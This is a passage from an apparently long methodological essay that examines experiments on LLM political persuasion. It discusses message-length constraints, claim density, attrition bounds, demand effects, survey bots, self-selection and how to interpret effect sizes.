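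The delay was easy to set. The software held back each reply for a randomly drawn time that averaged 92 seconds. Length was more difficult, because models do not reliably obey an instruction to write a certain number of words. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore changed the number in each model's prompt every day, depending on what the model had written so far:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

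- *E* is the average message length they wanted, about 51 words.
- *M* is the model's own average so far.
- *p* is the share of the planned sample that they had already collected.

If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5 = 42 words, the length per message in the second half that would bring its overall average to 51. The method matches only the average length, so a persuadee who took part early may have seen longer messages than one who took part late. The final average was 55 words.

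| | Unconstrained LLM | Constrained LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each message | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Words per conversation (turns × words per message) | about 1,900 | about 350 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |

The constrained LLM was 4.2 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). People stayed for almost the same number of turns, so leaving earlier doesn't explain the difference. In both groups, persuadees also wrote replies and an LLM responded to them. The amount or speed of text can therefore matter a great deal even when the number of turns is the same.

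The comparison does not show how much of the 4.2-point loss comes from shorter messages and how much from slower replies, because the constraint changed both. Waiting 92 seconds for each reply adds up to nearly 10 minutes per conversation, during which a persuadee might get bored, switch to another window, or think of counterarguments. If so, a slow LLM would be less persuasive even if it wrote 294 words each time. But the pauses might instead make the LLM seem more human or give people time to absorb what they had read, in which case the loss from shorter messages could be larger than 4.2 points.

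Two more arms would settle this by forming a factorial design with the existing ones. One would use short messages with no delay, and the other would use long messages with a 92-second delay.

Persuadees' ratings of their partners are more consistent with an explanation based on content. On 0–100 scales, the constraint lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the chat was fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the LLM's rating for seeming human rose by 7.5. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind may rate the arguments as stronger because of it. The ratings also cannot separate the effect of short messages from that of slow ones, since a person who expects an answer within a second may find the whole conversation worse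 if each reply takes a minute and a half.

The constrained LLM still had an effect of almost 10 points, about 70% of what it achieved without the constraint, despite writing less than a fifth as many words. The gap of about 3 points between this and the 6 or 7 points for a 200-word message can't be attributed to the exchange itself, because the figures come from different experiments. The 2026 experiment used newer models, told all of them to concentrate on information, and covered issues that the debaters had chosen. It would need its own static-message arm to isolate the effect of the exchange.

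### Does the number of claims explain the difference?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation is an important reason why LLMs persuade. They call this number "information density" in the 2025 paper and "claim density" in the 2026 one, although it is a total rather than a rate. The constrained LLM made fewer claims than the unconstrained LLM (12 compared with 37), but it made more claims per 100 words (about 3.4 compared with 1.9).

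For the 2025 study, an LLM counted the claims in all the persuasive conversations. The researchers then calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each of the eight prompts in each round of chats. Across prompts, each additional claim went with an increase of 0.30 points in persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The averages for Study 3 show the pattern and its exceptions:

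| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Mega | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| None (basic prompt) | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The prompt that produced the most claims was the most persuasive, and the two that produced the fewest were the least persuasive. But the norms prompt was 2.8 points less persuasive than the mega prompt, even though it produced almost as many claims. It was also less persuasive than the basic prompt, which produced about a third as many claims. Claims about what other people think may be less convincing than claims about what a policy would do. In the first round of Study 1, the debate prompt was slightly more persuasive than the information prompt, although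 it produced 5.7 claims per chat and the information prompt produced 8.9.

The software assigned prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in both claims and opinions. But the claims may not have caused the differences in opinion, because a prompt that asks for evidence can also make the LLM more direct, specific, confident or long-winded, and any of these could persuade people.

In Study 2, the reward model increased the number of claims the Llama models made by 1.15 per conversation and made the models 2.3 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this as evidence that methods which increase persuasion also increase the number of claims. But at 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain. The reward model must have been selecting replies that were better in some other way, or claims that were much more persuasive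 than average.

The constrained LLM departs from the 0.30 figure in the other direction. It made 25 fewer claims, which at 0.30 points each would predict a loss of 7.5 points, but it lost 4.2. This may be because each additional claim adds less as the number grows, so that going from 2 claims to 12 helps more than going from 27 to 37. The 0.30 figure would then be an average across the 2025 conversations, most of which contained far fewer than 37 claims. The two studies also used different models and issues, so the figure might not have carried over anyway.

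Chats in Study 3 with very few fact-checkable claims still had most of the persuasive effect of the average chat, which was roughly 10.6 points. Given the averages for each prompt, this implies about 9 points for moral reframing and 7 for deep canvassing, with only about two such claims per conversation. The number of claims may help to explain why some chats persuade more than others, but an argument about fairness or common sense may change someone's mind without containing anything to fact-check.

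The evidence from 2026 appears stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average number of claims against the average effect for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effects (R² = 0.89). On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, which allows for diminishing returns.

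An R² of 0.89 over 13 groups is weaker evidence than it seems. The LLMs made many more claims than the humans and were also more persuasive, so any other difference between them, such as speed or message length, would produce a similar pattern. The researchers then looked at humans alone and again found an R² of 0.89, but the first two experiments included only four human groups. With four points, two unrelated quantities would show a relationship at least that strong about 6% of the time. Among the AI groups, R² was 0.90, but these included the constrained LLM, whose messages were also shorter and slower.

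When the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in one statistical model, claims were more strongly related to persuasion. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small and not statistically significant. The number of claims may explain the LLMs' advantage, or it may be a good indicator of something else that LLMs do more of, such as covering many different arguments.

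Coaching provided a smaller natural test, because debaters who had studied the LLM's conversations made 54% more claims than before. If claims were related to persuasiveness as they were in the comparison of the constrained and unconstrained LLM, this increase should have made the debaters about 1.6 points more persuasive. Their measured improvement was 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is compatible with both that prediction and no improvement.

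Even if claims do cause persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention three ways this could work, which they say their data cannot distinguish. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

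A direct test would randomise the number of claims and hold the rest constant. Static messages suit this well because researchers could prepare 400-word texts with 3, 6 or 12 factual claims, fill the remaining space with reasoning that makes no factual claims, and check every text before anyone reads it. To separate the three explanations, they could show some participants only the claim that people with similar views had found most convincing. If that claim worked as well as 12, a long list would help mainly because it is more likely to include the right argument. In a live chat, researchers could tell the LLM how many claims to make, but they would have to count the claims it actually made, because the participant's questions also affect how many facts it brings up.

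## What can bias the estimate inside the survey

Random assignment makes the arms similar, on average, at the start. The estimate can still become biased later if different kinds of people drop out of each arm, or if participants report opinions they don't hold. Some participants may not read the conversation, and a few may be bots. Even without these problems, the estimate describes only the people who signed up.

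### People who leave before the last question

Attrition can bias the estimate when different kinds of people drop out of each arm. Suppose that people who resent being lectured quit a persuasive chat halfway through and never give a final answer. The treatment arm's average then comes from the more receptive people who stayed, so the effect looks too large. A control chat about dogs drives away fewer of the resentful people, so their answers still count in the control average. Attrition can also make an effect look too small, for example if people who are quickly convinced see no reason to go on.

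In the 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues lost 3.53% of participants after assignment in the first conversation of Study 1, 1.72% in the second, 2.70% in Study 2 and 3.21% in Study 3. They found some evidence that the losses differed between arms. When they filled in each missing final answer with the participant's starting opinion and repeated the analysis, their key results stayed substantively the same.

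Because so few people left, this check was almost certain to change the estimate very little. If 3.5% of an arm leaves and everyone else moves by 9.4 points, giving the leavers a change of zero lowers the average to 9.1. Under the harsher assumption that each leaver would have moved 20 points against the policy, the average would be 8.4. Attrition at this level therefore can't explain away a 9-point effect, but it could matter for a 1-point gap between two models.

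In their 2026 comparison of LLMs with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues lost 5.0%, 4.3% and 4.9% of persuadees in the three opinion experiments and 3.5% in the donation experiment. In the first two opinion experiments, fewer people left the LLM and control arms than the arms with human persuaders, possibly in part because the humans replied slowly.

To deal with this, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which give a range for the effect without guessing any missing answers. Suppose the software assigns 1,000 people to an LLM and 1,000 to a human persuader, and 980 of the LLM group and 950 of the human group finish. The method assumes that anyone who would finish with a human would also finish with the LLM. Of the 980 who finish with the LLM, then, about 950 would have finished in either group and about 30 would have finished only with the LLM.

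The human arm contains nobody like those 30, so a fair comparison would leave them out. The researchers can't identify them, but they can calculate the effect for two extreme cases, one where the 30 are the people who moved furthest towards the LLM's position and one where they are the people who moved least. In each case, the researchers trim (0.98 − 0.95)/0.98, or 3.1%, of the fuller arm.

All the figures here are invented. In the table, the average change is 7 points in the human arm and 12 in the LLM arm. The 30 highest changes in the LLM arm average 55 points, and the 30 lowest average −25.

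| People counted in the LLM arm | Number | Average change | LLM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finished | 980 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Without the 30 largest changes | 950 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| Without the 30 smallest changes | 950 | 13.2 | 6.2 |

Among people who would finish in either arm, the LLM's advantage is between 3.6 and 6.2 points, before accounting for sampling error. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the whole range was above zero for their main comparisons between LLMs and humans.

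The width of the range depends on the difference between the two retention rates, not on how many people left. If both arms keep 95% of their participants, there is nobody to trim and the range shrinks to a single figure. That figure can be misleading, because the remaining groups may differ even when the rates match. For example, the LLM arm may lose people who dislike long messages, while the human arm loses people who are tired of waiting.

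In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee suggested that people willing to continue the chat might also be more receptive to LLMs. Lin and colleagues replied that 2,306 of the 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions finished the study, a loss of 6.1%. Their software had stored only complete conversations, so they couldn't tell at what point people left. They found no relationship between leaving and the candidate the AI supported, and the people who remained in the two groups were similar on more than 20 measured traits. At another referee's request, they added diagrams showing how many people they lost at each stage.

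This is good evidence that the two groups were comparable. It doesn't fully answer the referee's concern, because stubborn people might have left both groups at the same rate. The measured gap would then be accurate for those who stayed but too large for everyone who started. Lee bounds would not reveal this either, because the retention rates would be equal.

### Answering to please the researchers

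Many participants can guess what the study is about when an LLM defends a policy for nine minutes and they then see the same three questions again. Some may report more agreement than they feel to be helpful, and others may refuse to change their answers out of contrariness. These demand effects can bias the estimate in either direction.

Using a neutral chat as the control does not remove demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just talked about dogs has no hint about what that answer is, whereas a persuasive chat can reveal it. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But a common precaution is to keep participants unaware of the hypothesis, which is hard when the treatment openly tries to persuade them.

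Researchers can test for demand effects by trying to create them. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. If people try to confirm a hypothesis, the treatment effect should be larger among those who know it, but it was not. Even offering participants money for answers that matched the researchers' expectations did not consistently produce a demand effect.

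This result is less reassuring for persuasive chats. Participants who read one version of a short text may not know what the researchers are comparing, so telling them the aim gives them new information. If nearly everyone in a persuasive chat has already guessed the aim, the effect will be the same whether or not they are told, however much they want to please the researchers. The payments are more informative in that case, because they give people a new reason to comply with an aim they already know.

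The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises another possibility, that Mummolo and Peterson found no demand effects because their participants weren't paying attention. If so, their result would give little reassurance about LLM persuasion experiments, because a participant who reads closely enough to be persuaded by an LLM's arguments can also notice which position they support.

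In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted to one group of participants that they hoped for high answers and to another that they hoped for low ones. If these hints are at least as strong as any the experiment gives by accident, the average answer people would give without any hints lies between the two groups' averages. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider modest. But on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is about 4 points, which would be a large part of a 10-point effect if it applied only to the treatment arm.

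Jordan and colleagues found smaller effects when they asked participants the same question twice. Repeating a question should make a study's purpose more obvious, so this is some evidence against a strong wish to please the researchers.

### What a warning does

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested what happens when participants know that an LLM may be used to persuade them. Before the chat, they showed a randomly selected group a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

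In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the final score, an average of four opinion questions and a choice between two charities, by 1.8 points. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 6.5). The reduction was similar, at 3.5 points, in a third group that also learned which side the LLM would argue for.

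Orchinik and Rand estimate from the combined experiments that warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). In scale points, however, the average reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42-point change in the groups without a warning. The two averages weight the topics and experiments differently because Orchinik and Rand converted each result into a percentage before combining them. The warnings clearly weakened persuasion, but the estimate of "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests.

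Both percentages also somewhat understate the share of persuasion that the warning prevented, because they are calculated from the full 8.42 points. The LLM argued against most people's starting position, so some of those points are regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent.

The group that learned which side the LLM was arguing comes close to Mummolo and Peterson's test in a live chat. If participants wanted to give the answer they thought the researchers were looking for, naming that answer should have increased opinion change. It did not, which is some evidence against a simple wish to please. But a warning about manipulation may lead participants to think the researchers hope they will resist, so some of the reduction in opinion change could be a demand effect in the other direction.

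Attrition was higher in the second experiment than in any of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies. After assignment, 7.9% of people left the group without a warning, 10.3% left the group with the general warning and 11.6% left the group with the more specific one. Lee bounds for the specific warning would trim 4% of the group without a warning. Judging by the width of the published interval, this trimming could move the 3.5-point estimate by about 2 points in either direction. The first experiment lost only about 1% of people in each group, so attrition is less likely to have biased its result.

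If a warning weakens persuasion, Lin and colleagues' American result may be larger because they introduced the AI as neutral. In the UK study, returning participants had already read a debriefing, which may have acted as a mild warning and reduced the measured effects.

### Whether lasting effects and real actions rule out demand

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with people answering carelessly or saying what they think researchers want to hear. This is reasonable, since few people would keep up a polite answer for that long, but it applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. Five to ten months later, 1.9 of the LLMs' original 12.9 points remained, or about a seventh. The other 11 points could be real opinion change that faded or politeness that ended with the session.

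Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that chats with an LLM made people more likely to sign real petitions. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address, which takes more effort than moving a slider to please someone. Still, participants signed during a paid session, minutes after an LLM had urged them to, so a wish to please may still have influenced them. Even if the signatures were sincere, they would provide little evidence that the slider answers were, because the effects on signing and on support for the petition were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation.

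A more direct test would randomise the hints within a chat experiment. Half the participants would have a persuasive chat and half a neutral one. Within each half, the researchers would tell some people that they expect opinions to rise and others that they expect opinions to fall. If the persuasive chat's effect is the same under both hints, participants are probably not adjusting their answers to suit the researchers. Assuming the same spread and stability of answers as earlier, detecting a 2-point difference between the two effects would take about 10,200 people.

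### Inattentive participants, borrowed answers and bots

People who click through a study without reading usually make the effect look smaller. If they make up 10% of every arm and never change their opinion, a 10-point effect among the others becomes 9 points, and a 1-point gap between two models becomes 0.9. Researchers can remove these people, but should do so before assignment. Someone who fails an attention check after a long persuasive chat may have failed because the chat was tiring, so excluding them would create the same problem as attrition. Orchinik and Rand excluded 13% of recruits in their first experiment and 9% in their second for failing attention or bot checks.

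In a conversation, participants' messages provide further evidence of attention. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, participants wrote about 32 words in their first message and only 1.4 fewer in each later round. First messages averaged about 24 words in Canada and 15 in Poland. People who weren't reading would be unlikely to write this much, unless an LLM was writing for them.

Some survey participants use LLMs to answer free-text questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*). In a persuasion experiment, a participant could pass each of the persuader's messages to a chatbot and copy back its reply. Two LLMs would then be debating while the participant took in very little, which would shrink the measured effect. If a human persuader borrowed an LLM's arguments, humans would look more persuasive than they are.

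Fully automated respondents are harder to detect. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys. It had a 99.8% pass rate on instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose a respondent as non-human. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

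The writing test in the UK study relies on that assumption, since GPT-4 admitted anyone whose answer was coherent. Other common defences have gaps as well:

| Defence | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Short writing test | People who type nonsense or cannot write fluently | Text written by an LLM |
| Question with a hidden instruction | People who don't read | An AI agent that follows instructions |
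| Disabled pasting | Quick copying from a chatbot | Retyping, or an agent that types |
| Ending the chat after four minutes of inactivity | People who wander off | Anything that keeps replying |

Bots don't necessarily create a false effect. Random assignment spreads them across the arms, so they matter only through their own response to the treatment. If a share p of respondents are bots, then:

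measured effect = (1 − p) × effect on humans + p × effect on bots

If 5% of respondents were bots and the true effect on humans was 10 points, the measured effect would be 9.5 points when the bots never changed their answers and 11.5 points when they shifted 40 points toward the message's position. Researchers can't assume which is closer to the truth, because a bot's operator could instruct it to hold firm views or to be agreeable.

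Westwood showed that such an agent can work, but did not show that many surveys contain them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI creates problems for surveys but argue that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the danger and mix up separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that concluded chatbots were not yet doing so. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific. An outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the analysis rigorous but considered coordinated human fraud a broader problem.

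In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people who buy survey accounts and answer from other countries for money. Many looked like bots because their English was poor. Fluency requirements and writing tests should exclude some of them from chat experiments. Those who pass with an LLM's help might know little about British politics, and it's hard to predict whether that would make them easier to persuade or indifferent.

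### One scale for two candidates, and many tests

The main scale in the study by Lin and colleagues ran from Harris at one end to Trump at the other. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper, suggested that making people weigh the candidates against each other might inflate the effect. Lin and colleagues pointed to a separate question about how people would vote, which allowed for a third candidate or not voting. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chat than after the pro-Trump chat, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 percentage points lower. The result therefore didn't depend on the scale, but the two measures are in different units, so comparing them can't show whether the scale inflated the effect.

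Another referee asked for a correction for the paper's many statistical tests and suggested that the effects would look smaller after it. Lin and colleagues replied that such corrections change the evidence required to call a result significant, not the estimated effect. They then added a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. After it, they could no longer claim a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure, but their other conclusions did not change. They also labelled their comparisons between topics and types of participant as exploratory.

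### Who signs up to talk to an AI

Everyone in these experiments chose to join a survey panel and then to take part in a particular study. The consent form in the UK study mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, so people who dislike chatbots could leave before assignment. Losing them wouldn't make the experimental groups differ from one another, but it could make the average effect larger than in the wider public.

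Suppose that a chat moves people who trust AI by 12 points and everyone else by 6. If 70% of the sample but only 40% of the public trust AI, the survey would show an average effect of 10.2 points, while the effect among the public would be 8.4. Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, and smaller ones among older people and the politically involved, though the effects remained significant among people with low trust.

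Vargiu and Nai also named people's everyday use of LLMs as a possible confounder. Random assignment rules out this kind of confounding, but the average effect could still be larger in a sample with many regular users. In Lin and colleagues' later experiments, the effect seemed somewhat larger among regular users in Canada, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They found no sign of a difference in Poland.

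A referee raised the problem of self-selection, saying that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments. Lin and colleagues agreed and added to the paper that people who join panels and choose AI studies may show larger effects. When asked separately how well their participants represented American voters, they described the sample and pointed to their experiments in Canada and Poland. Those experiments show that AI persuasion isn't limited to Americans, but they are weaker evidence about people who avoid surveys, because their participants had also volunteered.

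Comparisons within a sample have the same limitation. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, the LLMs' advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but every subgroup consisted of people who had signed up on Prolific. Weighting can correct for having too few older people or too few people who distrust AI, if those who took part respond like those who didn't. Researchers could get some idea of how many people this assumption covers by reporting how many leave at the consent form and comparing that figure with the one from a similar study that doesn't involve AI.

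## How to read the size of an effect

If a chat with an LLM moves opinions by an average of 10 scale points compared with a neutral chat in an experiment that avoids these biases, everyone may have moved slightly, or a minority may have moved a lot. For example, a fifth of participants could have moved by 50 points and the rest not at all.

Researchers who measure opinions before and after the chat can partly tell these cases apart by checking how much the changes vary. If opinions have a standard deviation of 28 points and first and final answers correlate at 0.8, changes in the control arm will have a standard deviation of about 18 points because people answer inconsistently. If the LLM moved everyone by exactly 10 points, changes in the conversation arm would have the same standard deviation. If it moved a fifth of them by 50 points and left the rest unchanged, the standard deviation would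 be about 27 points.

### Converting points into standard deviations

To compare results from different scales, researchers divide each effect by a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 28, an effect of 10 points is 10/28 = 0.36 standard deviations.

The standardized effect size depends on which standard deviation researchers use. A 10-point effect is 0.36 when divided by the standard deviation of people's opinions, which is 28, but 0.56 when divided by the standard deviation of the changes in opinion, which is about 18. Both methods are legitimate, so a 0.36 in one paper and a 0.56 in another may represent identical effects.

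Excluding people with firm views also makes the standardised effect larger, even if the chat moves nobody any further, because it reduces the standard deviation. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated a conspiracy theory's likelihood between 25 and 75. If their first answers were spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation would be about 14, and a 10-point effect would be 0.69 standard deviations.

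The opposite happens in a polarised electorate. The regression tables in Lin and colleagues' supplement imply that final answers had a standard deviation of about 43 points on the Harris–Trump scale and about 38 on the Canadian scale. The Harris–Trump figure is large because most people answered near one end of the scale or the other. The gap between the opposing AIs was therefore 0.07 standard deviations in the United States and 0.27 in Canada. The Canadian gap was 3.5 times as large as the American one in scale points and about 4 times as large in standard deviations.

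### Converting points into people who change sides

A campaign usually cares less about the average than about how many people end up on its side. Any conversion from one to the other rests on assumptions, usually that opinions follow a bell curve, that everyone moves by the same amount, and that anyone above a fixed point on the scale counts as a supporter. Under these assumptions, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations has the following results:

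| Supporters without the chat | Supporters after the chat | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 20% | 32% | 12 |
| 43% | 57% | 14 |
| 80% | 89% | 9 |

The difference can reach at most about 14 percentage points, when the shift moves the middle of the bell curve, where most people are, across the dividing line. If most people are already on the same side of an issue, fewer are close enough to the line to cross it.

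Real opinions don't always follow the model. A field experiment covered in the section on ordinary chatbot use reported an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and also 21 percentage points, which is well above the model's limit. If a study asked a yes/no question, the percentage-point change it measured is better than any conversion from standard deviations.

Lin and colleagues asked both kinds of question, and their results show that the two are only loosely connected. All the figures below are differences between groups that talked to opposing AIs, and those for Canada and Poland cover only AIs given the standard instruction.

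| Election | Gap on the 0–100 preference scale | Gap in the share choosing each candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, runoff | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

The same Polish conversations changed Nawrocki's share by 6.3 percentage points on the first-round question (confidence interval 2.2 to 10.3) and by 13.3 points on the runoff question (8.1 to 18.4). Some of the difference may be chance, since the intervals are wide, but the questions also offered different choices. In the first round, someone who had come to like Nawrocki more could still prefer a third candidate. The runoff question allowed only the two candidates on the preference scale, so a shift between them was more likely to change the answer.

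### The persuasion rate

A chat can't win over people who would have supported the policy anyway. The persuasion rate allows for this by dividing the effect by the share of people who were still available to persuade:

persuasion rate = (supporters after the chat − supporters in the control arm) / (100% − supporters in the control arm)

If 40% of the control arm and 49% of the conversation arm support a policy, the effect is 9 percentage points. Dividing this by the 60% of the control arm who don't support the policy gives a persuasion rate of 9/60 = 15%. If a more popular policy has 80% support in the control arm and 83% in the conversation arm, the effect is only 3 percentage points because there were fewer people left to convince, but the persuasion rate is again 3/20 = 15%.

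The persuasion rate is a net figure. Suppose the first chat won over 12 people in every hundred and put off 3 who would otherwise have supported the policy. It would then have persuaded 12 of the 60 available people, or 20%, but the formula would still give 15%.

The control arm also has to be a group that no one tried to persuade either way. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, 48.5% of people chose Harris after talking with the pro-Trump AI and 51.6% after talking with the pro-Harris AI, adjusted for their first answers. Putting these shares into the formula gives about 6%. But the pro-Trump AI had probably talked some people out of choosing Harris, so 6% is too high for the pro-Harris chat alone.

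### How many opponents would have switched anyway?

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of persuadees who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking with an LLM, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the different groups of human persuaders. This does not necessarily mean that the LLMs converted almost half of their opponents.

Some of these people would have switched without any persuasion. Someone who answers 47 before the chat and 52 after it has crossed the middle of the scale but may not have changed their mind. The relevant comparison is with the share of opponents who switched after the neutral chat, which the paper's main text does not give.

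A rough calculation suggests this share could be substantial. It assumes that opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 28, that first and final answers correlate at 0.8, and that a persuader moves everyone by the same amount.

| Effect of the conversation (scale points) | Initial opponents who end up above 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 7 | 32% |
| 14 | 44% |

Even with no persuasion, a fifth of opponents would appear to become supporters. That share would be 14% if the two answers correlated at 0.9. About as many supporters would appear to switch the other way, so total support would not change, but a figure for opponents alone leaves out those supporters.

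The model is crude, but its last two rows are close to the results for human persuaders and LLMs, whose average effects were about 7 and 13 points respectively. The true control share was probably below 24%, because even the least effective human persuaders moved people towards the policy.

If the control share was 20%, the LLMs caused 28 of the 48 percentage points, and their persuasion rate among opponents was 28/80 = 35%. If the control share was 10%, they caused 38 points and the rate was 42%. The control share doesn't affect the LLMs' advantage over human persuaders in percentage points, which is 16.5 (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1), but it does affect the ratio. Based on the raw shares, the LLMs appear 1.4 to 2 times as effective as the human groups, but after subtracting a control share of 20%, they would be 2 to 7 times as effective.

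### Averages, subgroups and maximums

The 2025 UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues offers four figures to anyone writing a headline:

| | All participants | Participants who initially disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | 15.2 points |
| Most persuasive conditions | 15.9 points | 26.5 points |

The largest figure is nearly three times the smallest, although all four come from the same project. Two of them are almost equal but measure different things, since 15.2 is the effect of an ordinary persuasive chat on opponents and 15.9 is the effect of the best chats on everyone. The figures for opponents are useful to a campaign that talks only to opponents, but they exaggerate the effect on a whole electorate.

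If researchers test many conditions and report the most persuasive one, its result will usually be partly luck. For example, if 100 conditions all had a true effect of 9.4 points, and each was measured with a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate would be around 14.4. That condition would appear to be 5 points better than average even though all 100 were equally persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues used cross-fitting to avoid this, which means choosing the winners with one part of the data and measuring them with another. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict opinion change from the study, model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. For each part of the data, they made the predictions with a forest fitted to the other parts. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculated the effect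 from those participants' actual answers. They left out the first conversation of Study 1, which used a different set of issues.

In the imaginary example, this procedure would still pick a winner by luck, but the luck would not carry over to the people used to measure the effect, who would show an average effect of about 9.4 points. The 15.9-point result is therefore good evidence that some conditions really were much more persuasive than average.

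The figure is still an estimate from 500 conversations, with a standard error of at least 0.8 points under the assumptions used earlier. It also depends on how many conversations the researchers selected. The 500 were under 1% of the roughly 69,000 available, and picking the top 5,000 would presumably have given a lower figure.

The 15.9 is the average for the top 500 conversations, which probably came from several combinations of model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. Study 3 alone had 128 possible combinations, with an average of about 140 conversations in each. No group of participants was assigned in advance to a "maximum persuasion" arm. Vargiu and Nai, however, describe the result as coming from one maximally persuasive configuration that combines all the methods.

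### Relative and absolute gains

The abstract of the study's preprint reports that post-training made LLMs up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%. These are relative increases in an effect of only a few points, so they don't mean that an additional 51% or 27% of people changed their minds.

The 51% apparently refers to a small Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a reward model chose its replies. The 27% is the increase from 8.34 points with the basic prompt to 10.60 with the information prompt. The first gain looks almost twice as large as the second in relative terms, but the absolute gains were about 3 and 2.3 points.

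The words "up to" also matter, because the reward model helped some models much less than others. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied it to commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the average gain was 0.63 points. Those models started from a higher effect, and their candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much. Applying the 51% to a commercial model with an effect of 10 points would predict a gain of about 5 points, roughly eight times the average gain they found.

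Any error in the control group's average also distorts relative gains, but not absolute gains. If this average were one point too low, the Llama model's true effects would be 5 and 8 points instead of 6 and 9, and the relative gain would be 60% instead of 50%. A paper that reports a percentage should therefore also report the two effects used to calculate it.

### Comparing two models

In Study 3, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76. OpenAI sold both under the same name. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two models as equal in size, so they attribute the difference to post-training. A claim about GPT-4o's persuasiveness therefore means little without the version.

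Subtracting the two effects gives 3.14 points, but the researchers got 3.50 when they compared the versions directly. The two calculations may have used different sets of conversations or adjusted differently for first answers. This small discrepancy affects one of the paper's main claims, that the gap between the versions exceeds the gain the researchers predict from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. That predicted gain is 3.19 points, with an interval from about 2.1 to 4.3, so it is less than 3.50 but slightly more than 3.14. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the gap and the predicted gain are similar in size.

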